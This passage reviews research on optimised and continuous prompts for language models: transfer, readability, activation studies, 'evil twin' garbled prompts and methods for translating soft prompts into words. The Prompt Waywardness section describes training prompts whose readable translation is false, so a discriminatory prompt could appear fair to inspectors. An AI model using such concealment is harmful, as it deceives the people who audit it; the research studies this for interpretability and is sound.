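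Templates for sentiment classification transfer much better. *RLPrompt* tested its largely unreadable two-token prompts on film reviews. RoBERTa-large scored 90.7% with prompts found using the same model, 89.9% with prompts from RoBERTa-base and 90.5% with prompts from GPT-2 medium, a next-word model. It scored 82.8% with the manual prompt. Transfer from larger to smaller models worked less well. RoBERTa-base scored 84.6% with RoBERTa-large's prompts and 88.2% with its own.

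One probable reason for the contrast with LAMA is that a sentiment prompt only has to make the right label word score higher than one alternative, which would happen half the time by chance. For fact retrieval, the right answer has to score higher than thousands of others. The sentiment label words are also the same for every model, so they may account for much of the apparent transfer. Measuring the accuracy of random two-token prompts on each model would help to show how much.

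Optimised prompts still transfer unevenly between current models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that the prompt that most improved the model it was optimised for made five of seven other models worse at chess puzzles, while a prompt optimised for another model improved all seven.

### Overlap with English prompts

To measure how English their searched templates were, Rakotonirina and colleagues also split each template at spaces and punctuation and looked up the resulting strings in a list of about 56,000 common words. For BERT-base's templates, 81.7% of the strings were on the list, compared with 99.4% for the manual ones. The measure detects non-words such as "slalomgraphers", but not irrelevant words such as "altitudes" in a template about who makes a product.

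Their second measure, semantic overlap, deals with relevance. The researchers represented each template as a vector using fastText, a system that builds word vectors from short sequences of letters and is independent of all 15 models. Let u_i be the vector of the searched template for relation i, and m_j the vector of the manual template for relation j. The cosine between two vectors is higher when they point in more similar directions:

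$$\cos(u_i, m_j) = \frac{u_i^\top m_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert m_j \rVert}$$

If the searched template for religion is related to religion, its cosine with the manual template for religion should be higher than its cosine with the one for birthplace. The overlap score is a t-score for the difference between matching pairs (i = j) and mismatched pairs (i ≠ j), so it increases as the difference grows relative to the variation between pairs.

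| Model proposing tokens | Model choosing tokens | Overlap score | Accuracy on the proposing model (%) | Average accuracy on 15 models (%) | Real words (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 5.30 | 50.1 | 26.9 | 81.7 |
| BERT-base | GPT-2 medium | 3.51 | 38.6 | 27.0 | 88.6 |
| BERT-base | T5-large | 3.29 | 41.1 | 29.5 | 86.0 |
| T5-large | T5-large | 2.43 | 42.0 | 18.9 | 71.9 |
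| T5-large | GPT-2 medium | 1.44 | 27.2 | 16.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 medium | 0.97 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 68.8 |

The top four overlap scores are statistically significant, which is good evidence that the trigger tokens for BERT-base tend to be about the right subject, as "headquartered in" and "marketed by" also suggest. This is the best evidence that searched templates are partly readable.

Rakotonirina and colleagues report a correlation above 0.9 between overlap and accuracy on the proposing model, and suggest that more effective prompts are also easier to understand. If this held generally, searching for accurate prompts would tend to produce readable ones, even without optimizing for readability.

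However, the correlation appears to rest on only six pairs of overlap score and accuracy. The pairs in the table give a correlation of 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.99. Even this interval is too narrow, because the six searches are all combinations of the same three models. BERT-base does well on LAMA and GPT-2 medium does badly, and this difference could produce most of the correlation. Among the three searches in which BERT-base proposed the tokens, the one with the lowest overlap had the second-highest accuracy.

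The correlation also compares whole sets of 41 templates, so it doesn't show whether the more readable templates within BERT-base's set are more accurate, which an engineer choosing between two templates would need to know.

The researchers had expected templates with more overlap to transfer better. They reject this idea because the templates that transferred best, from BERT-base and T5-large together, had an overlap score of 3.29, compared with 5.30 for those from BERT-base alone. The best-transferring templates did contain more real words than BERT-base's, but the templates from BERT-base and GPT-2 medium contained even more and transferred no better than BERT-base's.

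A prompt can also have a high overlap score while giving away answers, since "striker" and "defensive" are close in meaning to "plays in position". FastText normally averages the word vectors in a sequence, which ignores word order. If the researchers used it this way, shuffling BERT-base's templates would leave their overlap scores unchanged while removing 77% of their accuracy.

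## How next-word models process opaque prompts

Shuffling and deleting trigger tokens can show which ones a model depends on, but not how it processes them. The most detailed studies of that question use next-word models with unreadable prompts, and they have led to two accounts. One is that a model processes unreadable prompts by a route it doesn't use for English, and the other is that it processes them much like any other text.

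Some of the findings may not carry over to masked models. A next-word model makes its prediction at the last position in the text, so the last token influences the output more directly than earlier ones. BERT's searched templates also depend most on their last token, but that may be because it is next to the blank, and the pattern might disappear if the template had tokens on both sides. Many of the experiments also require a prompt to make the model reproduce a whole sentence, while a masked model usually fills in a single word.

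### Activation patterns in OPT

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared three kinds of LAMA template, which were written by people, found by AutoPrompt (five tokens), or made of five trained continuous vectors. They tested these on two frozen next-word models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. They dropped templates with less than 10% accuracy and relations that lacked a good enough template of any kind, which left 21 relations for the smaller model and 24 for the larger.

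| Measure | Model | Human | Searched | Continuous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | OPT-350m | 29.5 | 43.4 | 54.9 |
| Accuracy (%) | OPT-1.3b | 28.8 | 46.1 | 58.0 |
| Perplexity | OPT-350m | 600 | 40,900 | – |
| Perplexity | OPT-1.3b | 400 | 30,300 | – |
| Output entropy | OPT-350m | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Output entropy | OPT-1.3b | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For tokens w₁ to wₙ,

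$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) \right)$$

A perplexity of 400 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens is 1/400. BERT has no direct equivalent, because it doesn't predict each token from the ones before it. For OPT-1.3b, searched templates had about 75 times the perplexity of human ones, yet they were 17 points more accurate. Kervadec and colleagues find it paradoxical that a model trained to imitate English performs better with prompts so unlike English.

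Part of the explanation may be the bias towards common answers that other researchers found in BERT. One template that the search found for continents was "[place] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", followed by the answer, and it did better than "[place] belongs to the continent of". Antarctica is by far the most common answer for continents in LAMA, and this search evidently allowed it as a trigger token, unlike Shin and colleagues' search. The OPT study has no test with balanced answers, so it's unclear how much of the 17 points comes from templates that reveal a common answer.

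The same problem affects the entropy figures. Entropy is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few answers. Kervadec and colleagues take the low values for searched templates as a sign that the model is confident when it is right, but a template that pushed the model towards "Antarctica" for every place would also produce low entropy.

To compare what happens inside the models, they looked at the feed-forward part of each layer, which contains thousands of units. A unit counts as active for a template if its value is above zero for more than 20% of the relation's subjects. If A and B are the sets of active units for two templates of the same relation, their activation overlap is

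$$\text{overlap} = 100 \times \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For example, if two templates each activate 300 units and share 100 of them, the two sets contain 500 different units and the overlap is 100/500, or 20%. If they share 200, the overlap is 200/400, or 50%.

The average overlap was 13 to 26 for templates of different kinds and 33 to 66 for templates of the same kind. If two templates activate equally many units, they therefore share 23% to 41% of them when they are of different kinds and 50% to 80% when they are of the same kind. A linear classifier could also tell the kinds apart from the activations in any single layer, even on relations it had not seen in training.

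### Whether low overlap means a separate route

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have developed a "distinct pathway" for unnatural language. Their results do show that human and searched templates activate largely different units throughout the network. The difference in vocabulary alone might explain this if it occurred only in the first layers.

The claim that the model processes searched templates by a separate route is stronger, and it needs a comparison with other unusual text. The human templates for a relation are close paraphrases, so they should activate many of the same units. A list of English keywords or a line of computer code might overlap with them as little as trigger tokens do. In that case, the low overlap would show only that unusual text activates different units from ordinary text. The measure is also lower when two templates activate different numbers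 of units. If one activates 300 units and the other 600, their overlap can't exceed 50. In the first layer, the searched templates activated more units than the human ones.

The researchers also looked for units typical of each kind of template and checked which vocabulary items activated them in Wikipedia text. In OPT-350m, the units typical of human templates responded to words like "why", "really" and "noticed", while those typical of searched templates responded to programming terms such as "handler" and "iterator". The researchers tentatively conclude that only natural language uses "a genuinely linguistic circuit". But only four units in each model met their criteria for searched templates, and in OPT-1.3b those four responded to many ordinary words, including "extreme", "appalling" and "complex". The evidence for a circuit is therefore weak, although looser criteria gave similar results.

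An active unit may also have no effect on the answer, which researchers can test by interfering with it. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) ran a similar test in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They searched for unreadable prompts that made next-word models respond as they did to given English prompts. As in the OPT study, simple classifiers could easily distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the model's activations. The researchers then set to zero the features whose average values differed most between the two kinds, and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same.

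In most layers, zeroing the features that distinguish unreadable prompts harmed unreadable and English prompts about equally. It did more harm than zeroing random features, so the features did matter. The researchers had expected more damage to the unreadable prompts, which should have occurred if those prompts worked through these features. The result counts against the simplest version of the separate-route account, in which the features that distinguish unreadable prompts also make them work, but it doesn't rule out a separate route elsewhere. Also, some of the chosen features may be ones that English prompts activate more strongly, and zeroing those would harm English prompts.

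### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, gave unreadable prompts of this sort their name. An evil twin is a garbled prompt that makes a model behave much as it does with a particular English prompt. To find one, the researchers sampled 100 responses to the English prompt and searched for tokens that made the same responses probable. They measured the difference between the English prompt p* and its twin p by the KL divergence, estimated from responses d₁ to dₙ:

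$$d(p^*, p) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ \log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p) \big]$$

One English prompt was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4, which saw only the responses, guessed that the prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" This guess had a divergence of 19.4, while the twin, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", was much closer, at 3.7.

The twin is easier to read than it looks. It contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". The most successful version of the search started from GPT-4's guess, which may be where "aerate soil" came from. But the guess doesn't mention ways or the number two, so the search must have found those. Someone who knew enough languages could also work out the subject of another twin, for a prompt about problems that could arise from using AI. It contains "problem", most of the Russian word for "which",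 the Danish word for "will", and then "caused", "To use" and "AI".

Melamed and colleagues guessed that a few related tokens drive the output and the rest don't matter. To test this, they replaced tokens one at a time with a placeholder for unknown text. The replacements generally changed the model's behaviour more for twins than for English prompts, which suggests that even the strange tokens matter. However, the placeholder is itself a strange token, so the test may mix the effect of removing one token with the effect of adding another. English is also redundant, so a model can often infer a missing word from its neighbours.

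The effect of shuffling depended on the model. For all seven Pythia models tested, shuffling changed behaviour more for the English prompt than for its unreadable twin in nearly every pair. For Mistral, this was true of only a quarter of the pairs, and for Vicuna there was no significant difference. So sensitivity to word order doesn't reliably separate unreadable prompts from English.

Twins found on Vicuna also worked on other companies' models. The share that led a model to answer the original prompt faithfully, as judged by GPT-4, ranged from 36% for Claude 3 Haiku to 75% for Gemini Pro. This is easier to explain if the twins worked through words like "aerate soil" than if they exploited quirks of Vicuna.

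### Four roles for tokens

*Evil twins are not that evil* looks at what individual tokens contribute. Three of its four authors had carried out the OPT study. The team took passages from Wikipedia, let the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model continue each one, and searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuation. Their main analysis covers 208 of these prompts.

One passage ended with a critic's name followed by "of Slant Magazine wrote," and an opening quotation mark. Pythia continued it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The search found a jumble that had the same effect. It contained "pulls", "proper", "Ryan", "184", "critics" and "embry", and also ended in an opening quotation mark.

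The researchers could almost never delete or replace a prompt's last token without changing the continuation. This token usually fits what comes next, as the quotation mark does here. They checked this fit against the Pile, Pythia's training text. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the searched prompts never occur there, but the pair formed by a prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as a pair in ordinary text.

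Some other tokens are prunable, meaning that deleting them doesn't change the continuation. In the film prompt, "proper" and "184" are prunable. The researchers could shorten 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens each, or about 1.9 of the ten tokens when averaged over all prompts. The search had to fill exactly ten positions, so some tokens may only take up space. The proportion of prompts that could be shortened varies between models and was only 27% for an instruction-tuned version of OLMo.

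The remaining tokens are fillers or key tokens. To tell them apart, the researchers tried each of the 10,000 most common tokens in each position and counted the substitutes that left the continuation unchanged. Fillers have many substitutes, mostly unrelated in meaning, although some token is still needed in that position. For example, "Accordingly" could replace "Several" in a prompt that Pythia continued with "as if they were a single bird". Key tokens have few substitutes, which tend to be related to the original, such as "Iran" for "Tehran" and "Irish" for "Ireland". There is no sharp boundary between the two types, because the number of substitutes varies continuously from none to thousands.

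Some replacements changed the continuation in a way that makes sense to a reader. When "bands" replaced "feather" in the prompt about the bird, the continuation became "as if they were a single band". When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in another prompt, "the largest city in Arizona" became "the largest city in Canada". These examples show sensitivity to the meaning of tokens in an unreadable prompt, but the pattern was less clear overall. Among replacements that changed a single word of the continuation, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases. The token it replaced was closer to the new word in 48% of cases. Chance would give 50%, so the tendency is weak at best.

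The researchers then ran the same tests on the original Wikipedia passages. They could delete 61% of the tokens on average without changing the continuation, often leaving something close to a list of words. The passages also had key tokens and fillers, and the last token was again the most important. Shuffling either kind of prompt produced very different continuations. Their average BLEU, which scores how closely two texts match from 0 to 1, was 0.03 for the searched prompts and 0.02 for the passages. Keeping the last token in place raised these scores only to 0.06 and 0.03.

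The paper concludes that unreadable prompts work through the same processes as English. The similarities are good evidence for this, but they concern the model's outputs, not its internal processing. The deletion figures are also hard to compare because the passages averaged 39 tokens and the searched prompts had only ten, so the prompts had less room for tokens that do nothing.

### Reading a prompt after the fact

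The four researchers also labelled 1,971 tokens as important or unimportant to the continuation. The important tokens had a median of 2 substitutes. For the unimportant ones, the paper's text gives a median of 15, but its full results give 35. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because 15 is the median for all tokens, and excluding the important ones, which have few substitutes, should raise it. Important tokens also had fewer substitutes when words were analysed separately from digits and symbols, so the researchers weren't just marking every real word as important.

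This shows that unreadable prompts aren't completely opaque, as the paper says, but it doesn't show that people can use them to predict a model's output. The researchers could see the continuation as they labelled each token. In one prompt they marked "Greece" as important, and Pythia's continuation was "from the Greek Orthodox Church". Matching a word in the prompt to a word in the output is much easier than predicting the output. The researchers were also specialists in these prompts, and may have already known to look at the last token. A better test, for which the materials already exist, would give people outside the project each prompt with several possible continuations and ask them to pick the right one.

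### Scrambled sentences

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, argue that models filter out the noise in unreadable text and work out how the keywords fit together. They searched for garbled versions of short passages that two models could turn back into the originals. They then asked five other models questions about the passages. The table shows the five models' average accuracy, in percent.

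| Passages | Original | Words shuffled, with symbols added | Garbled by search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented facts about people and businesses | 98 | 54 | 80 |
| Easy arithmetic problems | 88 | 27 | 54 |

The search started from the shuffled versions, so the garbled passages keep many of the original words. In one arithmetic problem, Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and a seastar with 14 arms. The garbled version still contains "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers, so a patient person could probably guess the problem. When Duan and colleagues started without the original words and banned them from the search, the results were much worse.

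The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can use keywords in scrambled text, but it provides little evidence about prompts that never had an English original. The search doubled accuracy on the arithmetic problems compared with shuffling alone, so something in the new order or the added tokens must have helped the models connect the keywords, but the study doesn't establish what.

### Weighing the two accounts

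Ordinary language processing explains more of the evidence than a separate route does, including the recognisable keywords, the natural link between the last token and the output, and the similar effects of deleting words from English. The case for a separate route rests mainly on differences in activation, which could have a simpler cause. A useful experiment would measure the activation overlap between human templates and ungrammatical keyword lists written by people. If trigger tokens overlapped much more with the keyword lists than with the templates, there would be little reason to think that the model processes them by a separate route.

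Neither account explains why searches return unreadable prompts in the first place. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the cause lies in the search objective. A typical search looks for the prompt q that makes the answer a most probable, and ignores how probable q is as a piece of text. They add a term for this, and minimise

$$-\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q)$$

With this objective, their sampling method found readable questions for a small Llama model. One of them, "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century", produced the answer "Sebastian Vettel". A gradient search with the same objective still returned mostly gibberish when it started from random tokens, but it did much better when it started from a fluent question. So the gibberish is due partly to the objective and partly to the difficulty of getting from random tokens to English.

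Readable prompts can have unexpected effects too. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for fluent English instructions that don't mention the task and instead set a tone, a persona or a ritual. On seven reasoning and knowledge tests, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged 73.2% with these prompts and 68.0% with prompts that another method had optimised for each test. The main comparison has no run without an added prompt, so the competing prompts may have caused some of the gap by lowering accuracy. The unrelated prompts also included a relevant instruction, to answer the user's question directly. Even so, few readers would have expected them to work better than the optimised prompts.

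## Prompts constrained to be fluent, and continuous prompts translated into words

Adding a fluency reward to the search objective can make prompts more readable, but the model may then perform worse, and the text may still not explain what the model does. Researchers have also tried to make continuous prompts readable by translating their vectors into words after training.

### Adding fluency to the objective

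Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, searched for prompts for a frozen GPT-2 large, a next-word model with 774 million parameters. For a prompt z, an input x and its correct label word y, their search minimises

$$-\lambda_{\text{task}} \log p(y \mid z, x) - \lambda_{\text{fluency}} \log p(z), \qquad \lambda_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{fluency}} = 1$$

The second term penalises improbable text, as it does in the later *BayesPrompt*, which weighted both terms equally. At each step, the search moves the prompt's vectors along the gradient, adds random noise so that different runs find different prompts, and replaces each vector with the nearest word embedding.

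The best fluency weight was only 0.003, but log p(z) is a sum over all the prompt's tokens, so its magnitude can be large. Suppose a ten-token jumble has a log-probability of −126 and a task loss of 0.25, while a more natural prompt has −90 and 0.30. With the fluency term added, the total losses are 0.63 and 0.57, so the search selects the natural prompt even though it does slightly worse at the task.

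Shi and colleagues ran the search with and without the fluency term on SST-2, Amazon product reviews and AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. The perplexities below are geometric means, calculated from the average log-perplexities in their paper.

| Task | Accuracy without the term (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Perplexity without the term | Perplexity with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
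| SST-2 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 940,000 | 19,000 |
| Amazon | 75.3 | 86.4 | 1,700,000 | 34,000 |
| AG News | 74.6 | 76.4 | 3,400,000 | 25,000 |

Accuracy rose on all three tasks, so the fluency term at least did no harm, but the size of its benefit is less certain. The researchers tried five fluency weights and reported the best, which favours the fluent prompts. The gain on Amazon was large partly because the prompts found without the fluency term did no better than no prompt at all (75.8%).

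The typical "fluent" prompt is also not very fluent. Its perplexity of 19,000 is far above the 400 to 600 of templates written by people in the OPT study, even allowing for the different models. Some of the shorter, five-token prompts are much more natural. `Kubrick, "The Shining` has a perplexity of 13 and scored 87.5% on SST-2, almost the same as an unreadable prompt at 87.6%.

### What the effective prompts share

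Nobody would call `Kubrick, "The Shining` a description of sentiment classification, so Shi and colleagues looked for other properties that effective prompts have in common. One concerns the prior probabilities of the label words, meaning the probabilities the model gives them before it sees a particular review. To measure these, the researchers replaced the review with a neutral sentence, "This is a movie review", and calculated the entropy of the label words:

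$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log p(y)$$

If GPT-2 then gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two classes. Prompts with higher entropy tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.61 on SST-2, 0.75 on Amazon and 0.43 on AG News.

This may explain why a prompt consisting of "disappointing." and some punctuation scored 84.4% on SST-2, compared with 66.5% for no prompt. If GPT-2 starts with a preference for "positive", a negative word could cancel that preference. On LAMA, where the answers are unbalanced, AutoPrompt's templates made BERT's priors less balanced. In both cases, the search improved results by bringing the model's priors closer to the dataset's.

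One existing method balances the priors directly, without a searched prompt, by comparing each label word's probability after the review with its probability after the neutral sentence. It raised accuracy on SST-2 from 66.5% to 85.6%, so balancing the priors can account for most of the searched prompts' gain there. But on Amazon it raised accuracy only from 75.8% to 76.2%, so the searched prompts must have helped there in some other way.

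Effective prompts also relate to the subject of their task. Those for film reviews mention directors and films, and those for Amazon reviews mention products such as mascara and cigars. Shi and colleagues had GPT-3 continue the ten best prompts for each task and ten random sentences, and counted words related to the task. The prompts and their continuations contained far more of these words. This comparison doesn't show that the related words cause the higher accuracy, because the random sentences differ from the prompts in many other ways.

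A search without labels gives better evidence. It favors prompts that balance the model's predictions across many inputs and make the inputs more probable as text. These prompts scored 88.2% on SST-2 and 85.3% on Amazon, within about a point of prompts found using labels. On AG News they scored 68.0%, about 8 points below the prompts found using labels. For sentiment, balanced priors and a suitable subject therefore seem nearly enough to match a search that uses labels.

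None of the prompts stated the task. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts "still carry limited semantic meanings" and suggest that an instruction-tuned model might yield prompts that look more like instructions.

### When fluency costs performance

*RLPrompt* reports that requiring prompts to be fluent substantially reduced performance. Its classification experiments used RoBERTa-large, but its fluency test used GPT-2-xl, a next-word model with 1.5 billion parameters, to rewrite negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa. The researchers limited each of the prompt's five tokens to the 20 most probable after the previous ones, according to GPT-2. They scored each rewritten sentence for preserving the content, having the right sentiment and being grammatical, multiplied the three scores, and averaged the products.

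| Prompts | Content score | Joint score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searched, no constraint | 72.1 | 61.4 |
| Searched, fluent | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| Hand-written, average of three | 64.2 | 53.4 |
| Random tokens | 39.6 | 34.7 |

The constraint reduced the prompts' average perplexity from 254,000 to 82 but lowered the joint score by 15 points. The score fell mostly because the rewritten sentences kept less of the original meaning, although they had the right sentiment slightly more often than before.

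Readable prompts don't always do worse. One hand-written prompt, which introduced the output with "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive" (or "negative"), scored 62.3, about the same as the best unreadable prompt. The constrained search was limited to five tokens, so it could not have found this prompt. The drop in performance therefore comes at least partly from requiring fluency within a very short prompt.

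The fluent prompts are not obviously more plausible than the unreadable ones. One fluent prompt that made reviews positive was "I love my life (". The unreadable prompts contained "contrasts", "differed" and "Compare", which have more to do with reversing a sentiment.

*RLPrompt* reports that words with similar meanings kept appearing in the classification prompts its search found, such as "Absolutely", "Totally" and "downright" for sentiment. The researchers built short templates from these words and tested them on RoBERTa-large, a masked model. On SST-2, "[review] Absolutely [MASK]." scored 91.7%, compared with 82.8% for the manual template "It was [MASK]." and an average of 92.5% for the searched five-token prompts. A single readable word suggested by the search was therefore almost as good as the unreadable prompts.

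How natural a prompt sounds is a poor guide to its accuracy. "Absolutely" and "Downright" both make sense before "great" or "terrible", but "Downright" scored only 80.6%, 11 points below "Absolutely", while "Really downright" scored 90.4%. Perhaps "downright" appears more often before criticism than before praise, but few people would have predicted so large a gap. With the same model, "imentariesariesaryary" reached about 80% on AG News, as good as the average five-token prompt from the search.

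### Real words without a meaning

A search limited to real words can still produce a meaningless prompt. *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, which tested RoBERTa-large and GPT-3, took its candidate tokens from words and phrases in the training sentences. One of its prompts for judging grammaticality begins "as time game second family group company". The paper calls such prompts readable but not comprehensible.

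The paper argues that forcing prompts to have a meaning may remove useful information and make the model worse. It does not test this, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a mild preference for fluency need not hurt performance.

The paper also presents four examples in which adding a prompt corrected the model's prediction, highlighting the input words that most influenced the result. In one example these words were "won't" and "let alone", which the paper presents as a sign that the prompt directs the model to relevant clues. But two of the four examples come from tasks on which the prompted RoBERTa-large was hardly better than guessing. It scored 53.5% on RTE, and its correlation with the right answers on grammaticality was about 0.05. When a model performs this close to chance, a plausible explanation of one correct answer is weak evidence that the prompt helped it find the relevant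 clues.

### Translating continuous prompts

The simplest way to translate a continuous prompt is to replace each vector p with the vocabulary item whose embedding is most similar to it:

$$w = \underset{w' \in V}{\text{argmax}}\ e_{w'}^\top p$$

In 2021, Google researchers translated continuous prompts for a frozen T5 into words by finding the words nearest each prompt vector, measured by the angle between vectors. The five nearest words often had closely related meanings, as with "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors did not show this pattern. Class names were often among the nearest words, and prompts for the yes/no questions in BoolQ were close to "science", "technology" and "engineering", which fits a dataset where about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science. The translated prompts made little sense as sequences but seemed to contain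 clues about the task.

*Prompt Waywardness* tested whether such clues can be trusted, by training prompts that perform one task but translate into unrelated text. It used a frozen GPT-2 large. Let p₁ to p_L be the prompt's vectors and e₁ to e_L the embeddings of the words in the chosen text. The training loss is

$$\ell_{\text{task}}(p) + \frac{\gamma}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert p_i - e_i \rVert^2$$

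The first term rewards correct answers, and the second pulls each vector towards the corresponding word. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training. The researchers started each prompt at the embeddings of the chosen text and found that γ = 0.01 worked well for every task and text.

They used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile. They trained prompts for each text on five datasets, with three random seeds, and compared them with ordinary continuous prompts of the same length. The last column of the table shows how closely the translation matched the chosen text, where 100 is a perfect match.

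| Dataset | Ordinary prompt, accuracy (%) | Prompt pulled towards unrelated text, accuracy (%) | Match with the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AG News | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj (opinion or fact) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC (type of answer) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

Accuracy falls by at most 2% of its original value on every dataset except TREC, where it falls by 2.3%. One prompt that classified news with 89.2% accuracy translated perfectly into an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, which classified film reviews, translated into a line of computer code.

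When the match was imperfect, the errors sometimes reflected the task. One prompt for film reviews changed "passive" to "terrible", one of the dataset's labels, in a sentence about "passive sheep". This fits the earlier finding that class names tend to appear near trained vectors. A translation can therefore contain information about the task, but a reader can't tell which parts are informative.

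The method works because many different vectors have the same nearest word. Suppose "sheep" has the embedding (1, 0) and "film" has (0, 1). The vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5) both translate as "sheep", but they are different inputs to the model. A deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output, so prompts close to almost any text can do something other than what the text says.

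Matching a prompt to a given text reduces accuracy less in larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and 0.2% for the largest, with 1.5 billion. The researchers had difficulty matching the text while keeping the accuracy when prompts had only four tokens, but with seven or more the loss was small. They expect similar results for other architectures that represent words as vectors, which would include BERT and RoBERTa, but all their experiments used GPT-2.

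### What waywardness implies

The experiment shows that a translation can be plausible but false. *Prompt Waywardness* gives the example of a company that sells a continuous prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt might discriminate against a minority even though its nearest words describe a fair assessment, and a customer who read those words would be falsely reassured.

The researchers created their misleading translations deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary training produces them. But a reader who sees only the translation can't tell whether someone added the second term to the loss.

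They also pulled prompts towards accurate descriptions of the task. The average loss was 1.6%, about the same as for unrelated text, so being near the right words gave no advantage. The paper presents this as further evidence that continuous prompts "don't relate to the task being solved". That wording goes too far, since the prompts solve the task very well, even though their nearest words need not relate to it.

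Words may still have an effect when someone puts them directly into a discrete prompt. The misleading prompts work because their vectors differ slightly from the words' embeddings, whereas with a discrete prompt the model receives exactly those embeddings. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) measures a prompt's distance from faithfulness, which is zero when every vector is exactly a word's embedding. It measures readability separately, by perplexity. Shi and colleagues' search also avoids the problem by returning to real words at every step, so a person reads the same prompt that the model used.

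### Letting the model describe the prompt

Nearest-neighbour translation treats each vector separately and looks at it before the model has processed it. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, proposed an alternative called InSPEcT, which they first released in 2024. It uses the model's own ability to write:

1. Run the model on the continuous prompt and record the vectors at one of its layers.
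2. Run the same model on a text that describes a few other tasks, followed by placeholders: "x x x".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholders' vectors with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

If the recorded vectors contain a description of the task, the model should write it in the same format as the examples. For a prompt trained on SST-2, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

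The researchers used three Llama models and prompts of 7 to 56 vectors, and saved each prompt at several stages of training. They scored each description by how many class names it contained and how many words it shared with reference descriptions. Both scores generally rose with the prompt's accuracy and with its length. The class names still appeared when the researchers replaced the examples in the second step with nonsense or left them out, so those examples don't seem to supply the descriptions' content.

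Ramati and colleagues conclude that descriptions become more faithful as performance improves. However, they measured agreement with the official task, which can differ from faithfulness to the prompt. A prompt could reach high accuracy through a shortcut, and a description that mentioned only the official task would score well while leaving out how the prompt works.

Their test on SNLI, a large NLI dataset, comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Some words in SNLI occur unusually often with one class, so a model can use them as shortcuts. The researchers asked the model which features it was using. When its answer contained one of these words, the model tended to predict the associated class too often for examples containing that word. When the answer did not contain the word, there was no such bias on average. The descriptions therefore gave information about the model's behaviour that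 the official task would not. But this is a statistical tendency across many saved prompts, so it doesn't show that any single description is reliable.

The researchers also tried a few accurate descriptions as prompts. Accuracy fell from 95% with the continuous prompt to 8.4% with its description on AG News, and from 90% to 75% on SST-2. The descriptions therefore can't replace the vectors as prompts. They could still be correct, because a list of topics doesn't tell the model to answer with one of them.

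InSPEcT doesn't easily apply to BERT and RoBERTa, because they don't continue a text. The most direct test would be to apply it to the prompts from *Prompt Waywardness*. If the model described the task such a prompt performs, rather than the text its vectors were trained to stay close to, InSPEcT would have succeeded where nearest-neighbour translation fails.

### A trained translator

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, tested InSPEcT on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They found that its output depends heavily on which two layers it uses, and that most of the 1,024 possible pairs produce nonsense. They chose the pair whose descriptions best matched the known tasks. Someone inspecting an unknown prompt could not do this, because they would not know the task.

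They also built 5,500 small classification tasks with five classes each, such as "star", "comet", "galaxy", "planet" and "nebula". On the held-out tasks, InSPEcT's descriptions contained none of the correct class names. This result may understate how well InSPEcT can work, because they used one pair of layers for all of these tasks. Searching separately for each task would have taken about 95 days of computing.

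Their alternative is to train a copy of the model as a translator, using pairs of continuous prompts and written descriptions. On the test tasks, the translator named 80% of the classes correctly. The researchers also trained a second translator on a wider range of tasks. Its descriptions carry some useful information, but when used as prompts they kept only 32% of the continuous prompts' performance on average.

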